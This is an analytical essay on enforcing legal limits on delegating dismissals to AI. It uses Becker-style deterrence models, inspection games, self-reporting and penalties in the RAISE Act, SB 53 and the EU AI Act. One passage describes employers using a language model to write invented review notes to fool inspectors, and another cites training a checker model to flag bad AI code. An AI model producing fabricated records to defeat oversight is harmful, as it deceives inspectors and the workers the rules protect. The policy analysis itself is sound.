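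An employer worth $1 million can ignore any part of a penalty above $1 million. At a detection probability of 1.6%, it expects to lose at most $16,000 a year by delegating dismissals, while gaining $200,000. Deterring it would take a 25% inspection rate, the same as if the penalty were capped at $1 million. Deterring a family firm worth $300,000 would take a detection probability of 67% and an inspection rate of 83%.

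Limited liability makes the problem worse, because a company can arrange for the liable firm to have few assets. A retail chain could hire a contractor with a rented office and no savings to handle its dismissals, and the contractor would go bankrupt if an inspector caught it. Legislators can respond by holding the retailer liable for its contractor, or by requiring anyone who runs dismissal software to deposit a bond first. Even with a $1 million bond, the enforcer would need to inspect a quarter of all employers every year.

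The other response is to take something besides money. Polinsky and Shavell find that because prison costs the public far more than a fine, an enforcer should add a prison sentence only after raising the fine to the violator's entire wealth. Before that point, raising the fine and shortening the sentence would deter equally well at less cost. Under a duty of human review, they find that threatening prison is always worthwhile if fines alone don't deter enough, since people who comply never serve the sentence unless a court makes a mistake.

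Personal penalties also work because the manager who clicks "approve" usually gains far less than the firm. Suppose her share of the benefit is a $5,000 bonus. At a 1.6% detection probability, a personal loss of more than $312,500 would deter her. A five-year ban from management that cut her salary by $70,000 a year would exceed that. The firm could undo the deterrent by raising her bonus or promising to support her if inspectors caught her, so the law would have to forbid such promises and inspectors would have to find them.

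Some AI laws and bills already include penalties of this kind. New York legislators have proposed a RAISE Act 2.0, which would extend the state's law on companies that develop the most advanced AI models. A senior officer would have to certify each company's filings, according to PYMNTS. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a state office could also limit the computing power developers use, and that the attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities or restrict a model's deployment in New York. Another New York law restricts how companion chatbots behave with children. Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* lists shutting down the chatbot and destroying data among the law's possible penalties, which could affect even a company with no cash to pay a fine.

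However, shutting down a business hurts people who did nothing wrong, and prosecutors know this. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had about 28,000 employees in the United States in 2002, when a jury convicted it of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron. It gave up auditing public companies and collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, when almost nothing was left of the firm. If a health regulator could respond to unlawful AI use only by closing the hospital, it would probably let most cases go.

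### Greater violations and better concealment

A penalty also has to influence people who are going to break the law anyway. George Stigler observed in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970) that a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Economists call the incentive to choose the lesser violation marginal deterrence, and a uniform maximum penalty removes it.

An employer worth $5 million might gain $150,000 a year by delegating the dismissals of its hourly staff to AI, or $200,000 by delegating all dismissals. If the penalty for either violation is everything it owns, and the chance of being penalized is 1.6 percent, the expected penalty is $80,000 in both cases. The employer nets $70,000 from the smaller violation and $120,000 from the larger, so it delegates all dismissals. If the legislature instead sets the penalty for the smaller violation at $1 million,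 the expected penalty for it drops to $16,000. The employer then nets $134,000 from the smaller violation, so it delegates only hourly dismissals and leaves those of salaried staff to human managers. But another employer, which would gain only $50,000 from delegating hourly dismissals, would have complied under the heavier penalty and now delegates them.

California's "three strikes" law offers some evidence that people respond this way. From 1994, it imposed a sentence of 25 years to life for almost any felony by someone with two earlier convictions for serious or violent ones. Radha Iyengar estimated in *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb* (2008) that the law reduced offending by 28% among people who faced a third strike. However, those who still offended were 9 percentage points more likely to commit a violent crime, since a minor felony now carried as long a sentence as a serious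 one. Some also committed their crimes in neighbouring states instead. Employers with offices in several states would find it much easier than these offenders did to avoid one state's penalties, because they could move their personnel department to another.

Charges that grow with each day or each dismissal preserve marginal deterrence, because stopping saves the violator money. The Chinese export fines that Das and colleagues describe have the same effect, because they grow with the value of the illegal sales. The effect ends when the total reaches what the violator owns. An employer worth $5 million that owes $1 million a day has no more money to lose after the fifth day.

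Heavier penalties also give violators more reason to hide. Arun Malik showed in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (1990) that the highest possible fine may therefore not be the best one if violators can spend money to reduce their chance of detection.

Suppose the employer in the running example can pay $100,000 a year for staged reviews, in which a clerk opens every file and writes a paragraph about it. An inspector's chance of finding the violation falls from 80% to 20%, so the annual detection probability falls from 1.6% to 0.4%. With a $5 million penalty, staging saves an average of $60,000 a year in penalties, which is less than it costs. With a $12.5 million penalty, it saves $150,000. The employer then gains $200,000 a year from the violation, spends $100,000 on the clerk and expects to lose $50,000 in penalties. That leaves a profit of $50,000 from a violation the penalty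 was supposed to deter. The legislature would have to double the penalty to $25 million to remove that profit.

For delegated decisions, concealment would probably cost much less than $100,000, because a language model can write the invented review notes. If concealment cost $10,000, the penalty needed would be $47.5 million. Making concealment harder therefore does more than raising the penalty. If a software vendor keeps a log that the employer cannot edit, the employer has to make its invented notes match the log. A separate penalty for fabricating records would also help, since it is easier to prove that nobody opened a file than that a manager gave it too little thought. The employer may as well do a real review if faking one convincingly ever costs as much.

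### Reluctant courts and mistaken inspectors

A penalty deters only if someone is willing to impose it. In *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines* (1991), James Andreoni assumed that jurors worry more about punishing an innocent person when the punishment is harsher. They therefore demand stronger evidence as penalties rise, and convict less often. He showed that setting every penalty at the maximum can then encourage crime, and argued that the penalty should fit the offence. Eighteenth-century English juries behaved much as this theory predicts. The law prescribed death for stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house, and juries that thought this too harsh would value the goods at 39 shillings.

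To illustrate the effect of dismissals with invented conviction rates, suppose that courts uphold 90% of penalties of $1 million, 40% of those of $12.5 million and 15% of those of $25 million. At a detection probability of 1.6%, the expected penalties are $14,400, $80,000 and $60,000. All are well below the $200,000 gain, and doubling the penalty from $12.5 million to $25 million weakens the deterrent.

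Legislatures can avoid juries by letting an agency impose penalties under a lower standard of proof. Judges still hear appeals from the agency's decisions, and the US Constitution forbids excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court refused to let the government keep all of the $357,144 that a man had failed to declare when leaving the country, because the forfeiture was grossly disproportionate to the offence. An employer facing a $12.5 million penalty over a gain of $200,000 would have a good argument that the same reasoning protects it.

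Judges and juries are right to worry about mistakes, which also weaken deterrence directly. An employer that might pay the penalty anyway has less to gain by complying. Write q for the chance that an inspector wrongly penalises a compliant employer in a given year. Complying then costs qF on average and violating costs pF, so the penalty works only if

(p − q)F > G, or F > G / (p − q).

If one in a hundred inspections of compliant employers wrongly finds a violation, q is 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.02%, and the penalty needed rises only slightly, to about $12.7 million. The error rate could be higher, because California's law doesn't define "primarily" and inspectors may well disagree about what it means. If one in ten inspections goes wrong, the penalty needed is about $14.3 million. Even if all 10,000 employers complied, they would pay about $286 million a year in total for violations they hadn't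 committed.

Polinsky and Shavell's case for the highest possible penalty under a duty of review assumes that inspectors never penalize people who followed the rules. If they sometimes do, compliant people also risk a ruinous fine, and most would pay something to avoid that risk. With one error in ten inspections, a compliant employer has a 1 in 500 chance each year of a penalty that could bankrupt it. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the fine should then generally be below the maximum, with more frequent inspections to make up for it, even though this costs more.

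A second inspector who does not know the first one's result can remove many of the errors. If the two make mistakes independently, the rate of false findings falls from one in ten to one in a hundred, and the number of compliant employers wrongly penalised falls from 20 a year to two. This takes only 20 extra inspections. But both inspectors would catch a real violation only 64% of the time, so the penalty needed would rise to about $15.9 million. Two people reading the same vague statute would probably also make some of the same mistakes, so a clearer definition of human review might help more than a second visit.

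### Severity and certainty

Becker's trade-off implies that doubling the penalty makes up for halving the chance of detection. Criminologists and economists have tested something close to this many times, but nearly always on street crime. Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) concludes that the certainty of getting caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment, and that making long prison sentences longer prevents little crime. Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary's *Criminal Deterrence* (2017) similarly finds considerable evidence that crime falls when there are more police or better opportunities for legal work, and much less evidence that it falls when sentences are harsher.

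One likely reason is that offenders don't see every year of a sentence as equally bad. Polinsky and Shavell describe a case where much of the suffering comes from the stigma of having been in jail at all, so each additional year adds less. Impatience has a similar effect. Someone who counts each year in prison as 20% less bad than the one before, because it is further in the future, sees a ten-year sentence as only about a third worse than a five-year one. If the sentence doubles from five years to ten and the chance of conviction halves, the threat becomes about a third weaker for that person.

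Many offenders also know little about the penalty. In *The Deterrence Hypothesis and Picking Pockets at the Pickpocket's Hanging* (2002), David Anderson reported that 35% of the offenders he studied had not thought about the likely punishment before committing the offence. Of those convicted of growing cannabis, only 22% knew exactly what the penalties would be.

Harsher penalties do deter somewhat when people know about them, as California's three-strikes law shows. Because trial outcomes depend partly on luck, Helland and Tabarrok's *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (2007) compared Californians whose trials had ended in a second strike with others who were tried for a similar offence but convicted of a lesser one that did not count as a strike. Felony arrests were 17–20% lower among those with two strikes, but the law threatened these people with decades in prison for offences that might otherwise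 have brought a few years. Helland and Tabarrok put the cost at about $148,000 for each crime prevented, several times what a typical crime costs society.

The best evidence that longer threatened sentences deter comes from Italy, where parliament released thousands of prisoners in 2006 to relieve overcrowding. Anyone who committed another serious crime within five years would have to serve the rest of their old sentence on top of the new one. Two people with the same original sentence could therefore face different extra punishments because they had entered prison on different dates. Drago, Galbiati and Vertova (2009) used these differences in *The Deterrent Effects of Prison* to estimate that each additional month of threatened prison reduced the probability of reoffending within seven months by 0.16 percentage points. They also estimated that a 10% increase in the expected punishment would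 reduce reoffending by about 7%. Unlike most offenders, these people faced a threat of a specific number of months, and they had just left prison.

Hawaii tried frequent checks with small penalties. In 2004, a judge, Steven Alm, started a probation programme called HOPE (Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement). Probationers phoned a hotline every weekday morning to learn whether they had a drug test that day. Anyone who failed or missed a test went to jail almost immediately, usually for a few days, whereas ordinary probationers could break the rules many times before a judge sent them to prison for years. Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman evaluated the programme in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (2009), which randomly assigned 493 probationers to HOPE or to ordinary supervision. Within a year, police had arrested 21% of the HOPE group for a new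 crime, compared with 47% of the others, and 13% of the HOPE group had failed drug tests, compared with 46%.

The results did not hold up elsewhere. Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues (2016), in *Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment*, repeated the trial with about 1,500 probationers in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Overall, arrests were no lower than under ordinary probation, though drug-related arrests were. The sites had followed the Hawaiian model fairly closely, so poor execution does not easily explain the result. Perhaps the Hawaiian results depended on Alm himself, or on ordinary probation in Honolulu being unusually lax. Certain and quick penalties work better than severe ones on average, but that does not mean they work everywhere.

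It's unclear how much of this applies to companies. A large employer has lawyers who know the penalty, and it plans its personnel policy instead of acting on impulse. Fines also scale in a way that prison terms don't, since a $10 million fine hurts a solvent company about ten times as much as a $1 million one. So severe penalties may well deter firms better than they deter burglars. But the person who chooses to delegate dismissals may have left the company by the time it pays, and may ignore an unlikely penalty.

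In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward estimated that one additional water pollution fine against an American pulp or paper mill reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Almost all of the effect came from other mills concluding that the regulator was serious. Sanctions that did not involve money had no detectable effect. The mills had to report their discharges regularly, so the regulator already knew about most violations, and the mills learned only that it would act on them. An enforcer of delegation limits would usually not know about violations in this way.

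Together, these studies give some support to a penalty several times the gain, at least for firms that can pay. None shows that a penalty more than 60 times the gain, as in the running example, can make up for inspecting an employer only once in 50 years.

### Penalties in current AI laws

Most of the large penalties in recent AI laws apply to companies that develop AI, not to employers that let software decide dismissals. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers must publish safety frameworks, and developers must report serious safety incidents. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a business does not automatically become subject to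 the developer requirements by buying an ordinary AI application.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended text of the RAISE Act, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the original limits were $10 million and $30 million, and the change brought the law closer to SB 53, which caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Davis Polk, another law firm, notes that only developers with annual revenue above $500 million face civil enforcement and that private parties cannot sue.

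RAISE Act 2.0, which two New York legislators introduced at the end of October 2026, would set penalties by the day. PYMNTS calculates that a repeat violation could cost $90 million over 30 days. A federal bill would go further for violations of emergency orders against models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day and criminal liability for wilful violations, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). The bill would also bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in this area, which could block parts of the New York proposal.

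RAISE Act 2.0 would require developers to report every quarter how much of their AI research they had automated. It would also let the state limit the computing power they use for automated research if it judged this necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. Neither state's developer law currently restricts how much research a company may hand to its own AI systems.

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers but does not reserve any decision for a person. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law covers software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's discretion in hiring and promotion. An employer may use the software if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit and notified candidates. The law does not require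 any specific action if the audit finds a problem, and an employer could let the software choose every new employee and still comply.

The European Union's AI Act has features of both kinds of law. It regulates developers, but it also requires those who use "high-risk" systems to assign competent people to oversee them. High-risk uses include decisions on promotion and dismissal. This oversight duty is closer to a delegation limit, although it doesn't require a person to make each decision. The Act also bans some uses, such as most systems that infer workers' emotions.

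The table gives the highest fine under each law and the lowest detection probability at which that fine would deter an employer who gains $200,000 a year. Most of these laws would not apply to that employer, so the last column only compares the fines on a common scale. It treats one euro as one dollar.

| Law or bill | Highest fine | What it regulates | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
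| California SB 947 | $500 per violation | Limits delegation of dismissals and discipline | Over 100%, unless there are more than 400 violations a year |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Developers and users; requires human oversight | 1.3% |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Bans certain uses of AI | 0.6% |
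| New York City Local Law 144 | $500 for a first violation, then up to $1,500, with each day of use counted separately | Sets conditions on hiring and promotion software | About 37% for a year of use |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Developers | 20% |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Developers | 20%, then 6.7% |
| RAISE Act 2.0 (proposed) | $1 million a day, then $3 million a day for later violations | Developers, including their automated research | 0.7% after 30 days, then 0.2% |
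| Federal FRONTIER Act (proposed) | $10 million per violation per day | Developers under an emergency order | 2% for a single day |

The European fines look large enough for rare inspections to work, but the figures are maximums, and the Act requires fines to be proportionate. For small and medium-sized companies, it also applies the lower of the two limits instead of the higher. A firm with a turnover of €10 million would pay at most €300,000 for neglecting oversight, so deterring it would require a 67% chance of detection. The lower limit spares small firms a fine they couldn't pay, but the enforcer would have to inspect most of them.

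The penalties for developers are large compared with the employer's gain, but they can be small compared with what a developer gains from a violation. A company with revenue above $500 million would pay at most 0.2% of its revenue for a first violation of the RAISE Act. If skipping a required safety step let a developer release a model earlier and earn an extra $20 million, neither a $1 million penalty nor a $3 million one would deter it, even if detection were certain. The $90 million penalty that could build up in 30 days under RAISE Act 2.0 would deter it if the probability of detection were above about 22%.

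New York could plausibly achieve that. Few companies build such models, and the state already requires large ones to register. The attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, and RAISE Act 2.0 would add annual safety audits by state-licensed outside examiners. California's rule on dismissals covers far more businesses and concerns violations that leave much less evidence.

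## Whether the inspector will keep inspecting

Every calculation so far has treated the inspection rate as fixed. In practice, an official chooses it each year and has a reason to lower it once inspections stop finding violations.

Game theorists study this problem with the inspection game, in which an inspector decides whether to inspect, an inspected party decides whether to violate, and each anticipates the other. The running example becomes such a game with two changes. A thorough inspection now costs $20,000 instead of $5,000, and still finds a violation 80% of the time. Catching a violator is worth $500,000 to the inspector, counting the harm she stops, the credit she gets and anything else she cares about. With a penalty of $12.5 million, the average payoffs are as follows.

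| | Inspector inspects | Inspector does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Employer violates | Employer loses $9.8 million, inspector gains $380,000 | Employer gains $200,000, inspector gets nothing |
| Employer complies | Employer gets nothing, inspector loses $20,000 | Both get nothing |

If the inspector always inspected, every employer would comply, and she would waste $20,000 on each visit. If she stopped, every employer would violate, and a visit would be worth $380,000 to her, so she would start again. In an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing its own choice alone. The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning the inspector visits some employers and some employers violate.

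In a mixed equilibrium, each side must be indifferent between its two options, since otherwise it would always take the better one. Write c for the inspection rate. An employer that violates gains $200,000 and loses c × 0.80 × $12.5 million on average. These are equal when

c = 200,000 / (0.80 × 12,500,000) = 2%.

Write v for the share of employers that violate. An inspection costs $20,000 and brings the inspector v × 0.80 × $500,000 on average, so she is indifferent when

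v = 20,000 / (0.80 × 500,000) = 5%.

The inspector therefore inspects 200 of the 10,000 employers a year, and 500 of the 10,000 violate. Nobody has to decide at random, as long as 5% of employers violate and the inspector cannot tell which.

The inspection rate depends on the employer's gain and penalty, while the violation rate depends only on the inspector's costs and rewards. If the legislature doubles the penalty to $25 million, an inspection rate of 2% would be twice what Becker's calculation requires to deter employers. In the game, however, the inspector halves inspections to 1%, and 5% of employers still violate the limits. She catches four violators a year instead of eight, and they pay the same $100 million in total. Doubling the penalty saves the public $2 million on inspections but does not increase compliance.

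### Whether heavier penalties reduce violations

The political scientist George Tsebelis concluded that penalties do not affect how often people break the law. In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989), he accused Becker and other economists of the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", which is to treat a thinking opponent like the weather. Staying indoors does not make rain less likely, but police have less reason to patrol when drivers stop speeding. Tsebelis accepted that a heavier penalty may well reduce violations in the short run, before the police adjust. In his model, rewards for obeying the law also lead only to less policing. He applied the same reasoning to regulated industries, economic sanctions and managers who monitor their staff.

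Tsebelis cited a 1978 review in which Daniel Nagin found no firm proof that penalties deter crime. This is weak support, because legislatures often raise penalties when crime is rising, which could hide a deterrent effect. The later finding that longer sentences prevent little crime fits Tsebelis's model, but it would also be expected if offenders are impatient or do not know the penalties.

Tsebelis's result holds only if the penalty is high enough for inspections to deter violations. In the running example, an employer facing a penalty below $250,000 would violate the limit even if it were certain of an inspection, since it would lose less than $200,000 on average. Raising the penalty from $100,000 to $1 million would therefore cut violations from 100% to 5%. He recognised this threshold in his discussion of sanctions.

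The inspector must also be able to afford the equilibrium number of inspections. If she has money for only 100 a year, a $12.5 million penalty deters nobody, and all 10,000 employers violate. A $30 million penalty would bring violations down to 5%, because 83 inspections would then be enough. Many agencies probably have too little money, and for them a heavier penalty reduces violations, as Becker expected.

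A heavier penalty might also make each catch more valuable to the inspector. Suppose she gets credit worth 4% of the fine, or $500,000 at the original penalty and $1 million at the doubled one. Doubling the penalty still cuts inspections to 1%, but it also cuts violations to 2.5%.

Jack Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen, in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* (1992), objected that the result also depends on the order of moves and on violations being all-or-nothing. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, replied with two more complicated models, one in which each side is unsure of the other's payoffs and one with several kinds of offence, and got the same result in both. *Does Punishment Matter?* rebuilds the game from the findings of mostly British studies and concludes instead that severity may reduce offending, although rewards for staying within the law do so more reliably.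 The dispute therefore depends mostly on whether inspectors can change their plans and on what they want, which game theory alone cannot settle.

### Laboratory tests

Experimenters can set the payoffs and watch what people do. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) reports a test of the game on 196 people, and *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker 2009) describes the experiment in detail. The subjects earned money in a quiz. Half could then steal from one another over 30 rounds, with the thief gaining 5 points and the victim losing 10. The other half were inspectors, each assigned to one possible thief per round. An inspector could spend 5 points to check and earned 10 for finding a theft. The penalty for a caught thief was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the others.

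With these payoffs, the game predicts that people will steal half the time under either penalty, and that the inspection rate will fall from 83% to 20% when the penalty rises. In fact, both rates fell. Theft was typically 54–72% under the light penalty and 33–52% under the heavy one. Inspection typically fell from 48–64% to 31–56%.

The inspectors' persistence helps to explain the drop in theft. With a 25-point penalty, stealing loses money on average whenever the inspection rate is above 20%, and inspectors checked about twice that often. Even so, a third to a half of the players who could steal kept doing so at a loss. Rauhut and Junker reproduced these patterns with simulated players whose decisions were about half calculation and half random noise. They conclude that punishment deters because people reason imperfectly, but concede that the simulated results depend on the kind of noise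 they chose. The good fit is therefore only modest support for their explanation. Rauhut also found that people learned slowly in this game. An agency with a yearly budget and a staff of analysts might come closer to the theoretical prediction than his subjects did in 15 rounds.

In *Encouraging Compliance* (2014), Daniele Nosenzo and colleagues ran a workplace version of the inspection game. Fines deterred workers from shirking. But the employers kept the fines, so heavier fines also gave them more reason to inspect, and the standard model predicts less shirking in that case.

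*Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) tested whether enforcers do less when penalties rise. The experiment put 675 people into groups of three. One member of each group could take money meant for the German Red Cross, and another chose a detection probability of between 25% and 85%, with higher probabilities costing more. Enforcers paid for more detection at higher penalties, the opposite of what the inspection game predicts, but only when a participant had chosen the penalty and not when a computer had drawn it at random. Perhaps people read a deliberately severe penalty as a sign that the offence matters. The evidence is thinnest for the highest penalty, which was chosen in only four of the 151 groups where a participant set the penalty.

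People who could take the money knew the penalty but not the probability of detection. About a third expected more detection at higher penalties, and another third expected less. People still took the money less often when the penalty was higher. A legislature that wants employers to believe inspections are more likely would therefore have to tell them so, because a larger fine alone would not reliably convince them.

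Tsebelis's practical advice was to change the inspector's payoffs instead of the offender's. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, tested this with 200 subjects. Larger rewards for inspectors reduced theft, as the model predicts, but also increased inspections, which it does not predict. In the running example, either halving the cost of an inspection to $10,000 or doubling the value of a catch to $1 million would cut violations from 5% to 2.5%. Records from software vendors could help lower the cost of inspections. Larger rewards would give inspectors more reason to find violations where there are none. They also cannot bring violations to zero, because an inspector who works only for the catches would stop inspecting if there were no violators.

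Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, found the same pattern when they applied the game to training AI. One language model writes computer code, and another decides whether to flag it as wrong. A larger penalty for bad code improves the code, which weakens the incentive to check it. To counter this, they kept adjusting both models' rewards during training, which reduced made-up answers on programming tests by as much as 52% in a small model. A legislature could not adjust an agency's rewards nearly as often.

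### Committing to an inspection rate

Tsebelis argued that his result holds even if the police choose their patrols first. If they patrol more than the equilibrium amount, drivers stop speeding, and the police then want to cut back. This argument fails if the police cannot cut back. Suppose a law obliges the inspector to visit 2.1% of employers every year, whatever she finds. Violating then costs an employer $210,000 on average and brings in $200,000, so every employer complies. The 210 inspections cost $4.2 million. Without the commitment, the public pays $4 million a year and there are still 500 violations. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) contains a general version of this result, in which an enforcer who can commit should either monitor just above the rate that deters or not monitor at all, whichever is cheaper. Harrington's watch list also relies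 on commitment, because the agency has to keep visiting listed firms that have started to comply.

Legislators can commit an agency to keep inspecting in several ways. A statute can set a minimum number of inspections, though New York City's Local Law 144 does not. Legislators can also earmark money for inspections. A levy of $420 a year on each of the 10,000 employers would cover the cost, and the agency would not have to argue for the money every year. In a public lottery like Brazil's, anyone can count the names drawn, so people would easily notice if the agency stopped inspecting.

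Publishing the inspection rate is part of the commitment, since employers cannot respond to a rate they do not know. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, studied audits of whether AI companies remove people's personal data from trained models when asked. Auditors can test this only statistically, somewhat as inspectors can only estimate how carefully a manager read a file. Lin and colleagues prove that an auditor gets better results for the money by disclosing how intensively it inspects, because disclosure works as a commitment. This holds even though secrecy, which many regulators practice, gives the auditor an informational advantage. In their simulations, the AI company was better off as well. The disclosure covers only how much the auditor inspects, so an enforcer can announce a 2.1% rate without naming the employers it will inspect.

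The commitment can still fail, and an inspection rate that only just deters leaves little room for cuts. Cutting the 210 inspections to 190 would save $400,000 but reduce the expected penalty to $190,000, and every employer would then gain by violating. A 4% rate would leave room to cut inspections by almost half, but it would cost $8 million a year.

A rule that sets the number of visits also doesn't control how carefully the inspector looks. If boredom reduced her chance of finding a violation from 80% to 70%, the expected penalty at a 2.1% inspection rate would be about $184,000, which is too little to deter violations. Airport security agencies check their own screeners by having testers try to carry fake weapons past them, and an enforcer could check inspectors in a similar way by having a second team repeat a few inspections.

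Inspectors may also come to serve the industry they inspect, which economists call regulatory capture. An inspector who hopes to work for a large employer may value catching a violation at $100,000 instead of $500,000. If she chooses the inspection rate, a quarter of employers will break the limits. If the law fixes the rate, she can still inspect badly.

The danger is greatest when the inspected party pays the inspector. Industrial plants in Gujarat used to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were above it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment that assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass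 a plant falsely, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. The independence of the outside examiners in New York's RAISE Act 2.0 will likewise depend partly on who chooses and pays them.

*Both eyes open* (2023) models private regulators that would sell AI companies the checks governments require. If the government pays these regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour, they face the same problem as the inspector in the game, because they have nothing to earn when companies behave well. The paper instead proposes "vigilant incentives", which pay regulators unless they have missed unsafe behaviour that they should have caught. Regulators then earn money for being vigilant even when every company complies. To discover some of the missed cases, though, the government has to repeat a share of the checks. In the model, a detection rate of about 60% best matches what society wants, because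 stricter checking would also hold back companies that society would prefer to leave alone.

### Firms that change their conduct after a penalty

Commitment may also fail if a penalised firm modifies its conduct instead of giving it up. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models a regulator that commits to a detection technology in advance. A firm penalised for a harmful practice can stop, or it can pay to redesign the practice into a modified violation that the regulator has to detect anew. When penalties are capped, the model has three equilibria, in which the firm complies from the start, violates until it is caught and then stops, or keeps redesigning indefinitely.

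In the running example, with a penalty capped at $500,000, a redesign cost of $50,000 and an employer that discounts the future at about 5% a year, violating is unprofitable if the annual detection probability is above 40%. Between about 36% and 40%, the employer violates until caught and then stops, because the profit it could still expect is worth less than the redesign would cost. Below about 36%, it redesigns each time it is caught and keeps violating. Among 1,000 such employers, raising the detection probability from 10% to 30% would triple the regulator's cases from 100 to 300 a year, but all 1,000 would still be violating.

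In what Jin and colleagues call congestion, better monitoring gives the regulator more work but doesn't reduce harm until its investment passes a threshold. The threshold rises if the firm also uses AI to make redesign cheaper. In the example, if redesign cost $10,000, employers would keep redesigning until the detection probability reached about 39%. The result is theoretical and depends on the limit on penalties. If the employer could pay a $12.5 million penalty, a detection probability of 1.6% would again be enough.

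A regulator can also adapt by updating its rules. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) tested this in a computer simulation. Updating reduced harm to consumers but added churn, and it did not reliably stop firms from looking for the limits of the rules. When the simulated regulator replaced a vague rule with one that a computer could apply, the share of conduct close to the legal limit rose from 36.7% to 41.1%. A precise definition of human review would prevent some wrongful penalties, but it would also show employers the least they could get away with.

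Jin and colleagues add that congestion is worse when AI flags possible violations and people have to review each one. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 employers are violators, and a monitoring tool flags 80% of violators and 10% of compliant employers. Reviewers receive 1,350 cases, of which 400 are real violations. If they have time for only 270 cases, they will find about 80 violations. A tool that flagged every violator would raise that to about 93. A tool that still flagged 80% of violators but only 2% of compliant employers would raise it to about 183.

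## Reduced penalties for those who report themselves

An enforcer with few inspectors would find more violators if some of them came forward. They will do so only if they expect to be better off confessing than staying silent, so the law has to offer them a lower penalty. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that this need not weaken deterrence.

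In their model, a violator can report the violation and pay a fixed sum r, or stay silent and pay the full penalty F if an inspector finds out. If the chance of being found out is p, silence costs pF on average, so a risk-neutral violator confesses if r is no more than pF. If the enforcer sets r at pF, or a dollar below it, violating costs about the same on average as it would without self-reporting. The same people break the rule, but inspectors no longer have to check those who confess.

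In the running example, pF is 1.6% of $12.5 million, so an employer who confesses pays just under $200,000. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 employers would gain $300,000 a year by delegating and do so despite the penalty, while the other 9,000 would gain much less and comply. Without self-reporting, inspectors making 200 visits catch about 16 of the violators, who pay $200 million in total. With self-reporting, all 1,000 confess and pay about the same total. If the inspectors then spend their 200 visits on the 9,000 employers who reported nothing, the expected penalty for a silent violator rises to about $222,000.

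The saving is small because few violators would have been inspected anyway. Exempting 1,000 employers from a 2% inspection rate saves 20 visits, or $100,000. Kaplow and Shavell point out that the enforcer must also process every confession, whereas without self-reporting it collects penalties only from the few violators it catches. By their formula, confessions in this example save public money only if each costs less than about $100 to handle.

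The other advantages matter more when penalties are very large. An employer that a $12.5 million penalty would bankrupt may be able to pay $200,000, and a court may be less hesitant to impose the smaller amount. Kaplow and Shavell add that threatening prison for violators who don't report themselves makes confession more attractive, and nobody who confesses has to go to prison.

A violator might also confess to something minor to hide something worse. Suppose the payment is $50,000 for delegating the dismissals of hourly staff and $200,000 for delegating all dismissals. An employer that has delegated all dismissals could then save $150,000 by admitting only to the smaller violation. To remove that temptation, inspectors would have to keep visiting about 1.5% of the employers who made the smaller confession, instead of 2%, so most of the saving on inspections would disappear.

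### When the payment is too high or too low

If the legislature wants a ban, the payment also has to be at least as large as the employer's gain, G. Otherwise, delegating and then confessing is profitable. The payment must therefore satisfy

G ≤ r ≤ pF.

In the running example, the lower and upper limits on the payment are both $200,000. But if the detection probability were only 0.1%, the expected penalty pF would be $12,500, and no payment could meet both conditions. Employers would ignore an offer above $12,500. If the payment were lower, they could delegate and confess every year and still keep at least $187,500, so it would amount to a licence fee. Reduced penalties for confession can't make up for missing detection, because people confess out of fear of being detected. California's $500 penalty is so small that few employers would report themselves to reduce it.

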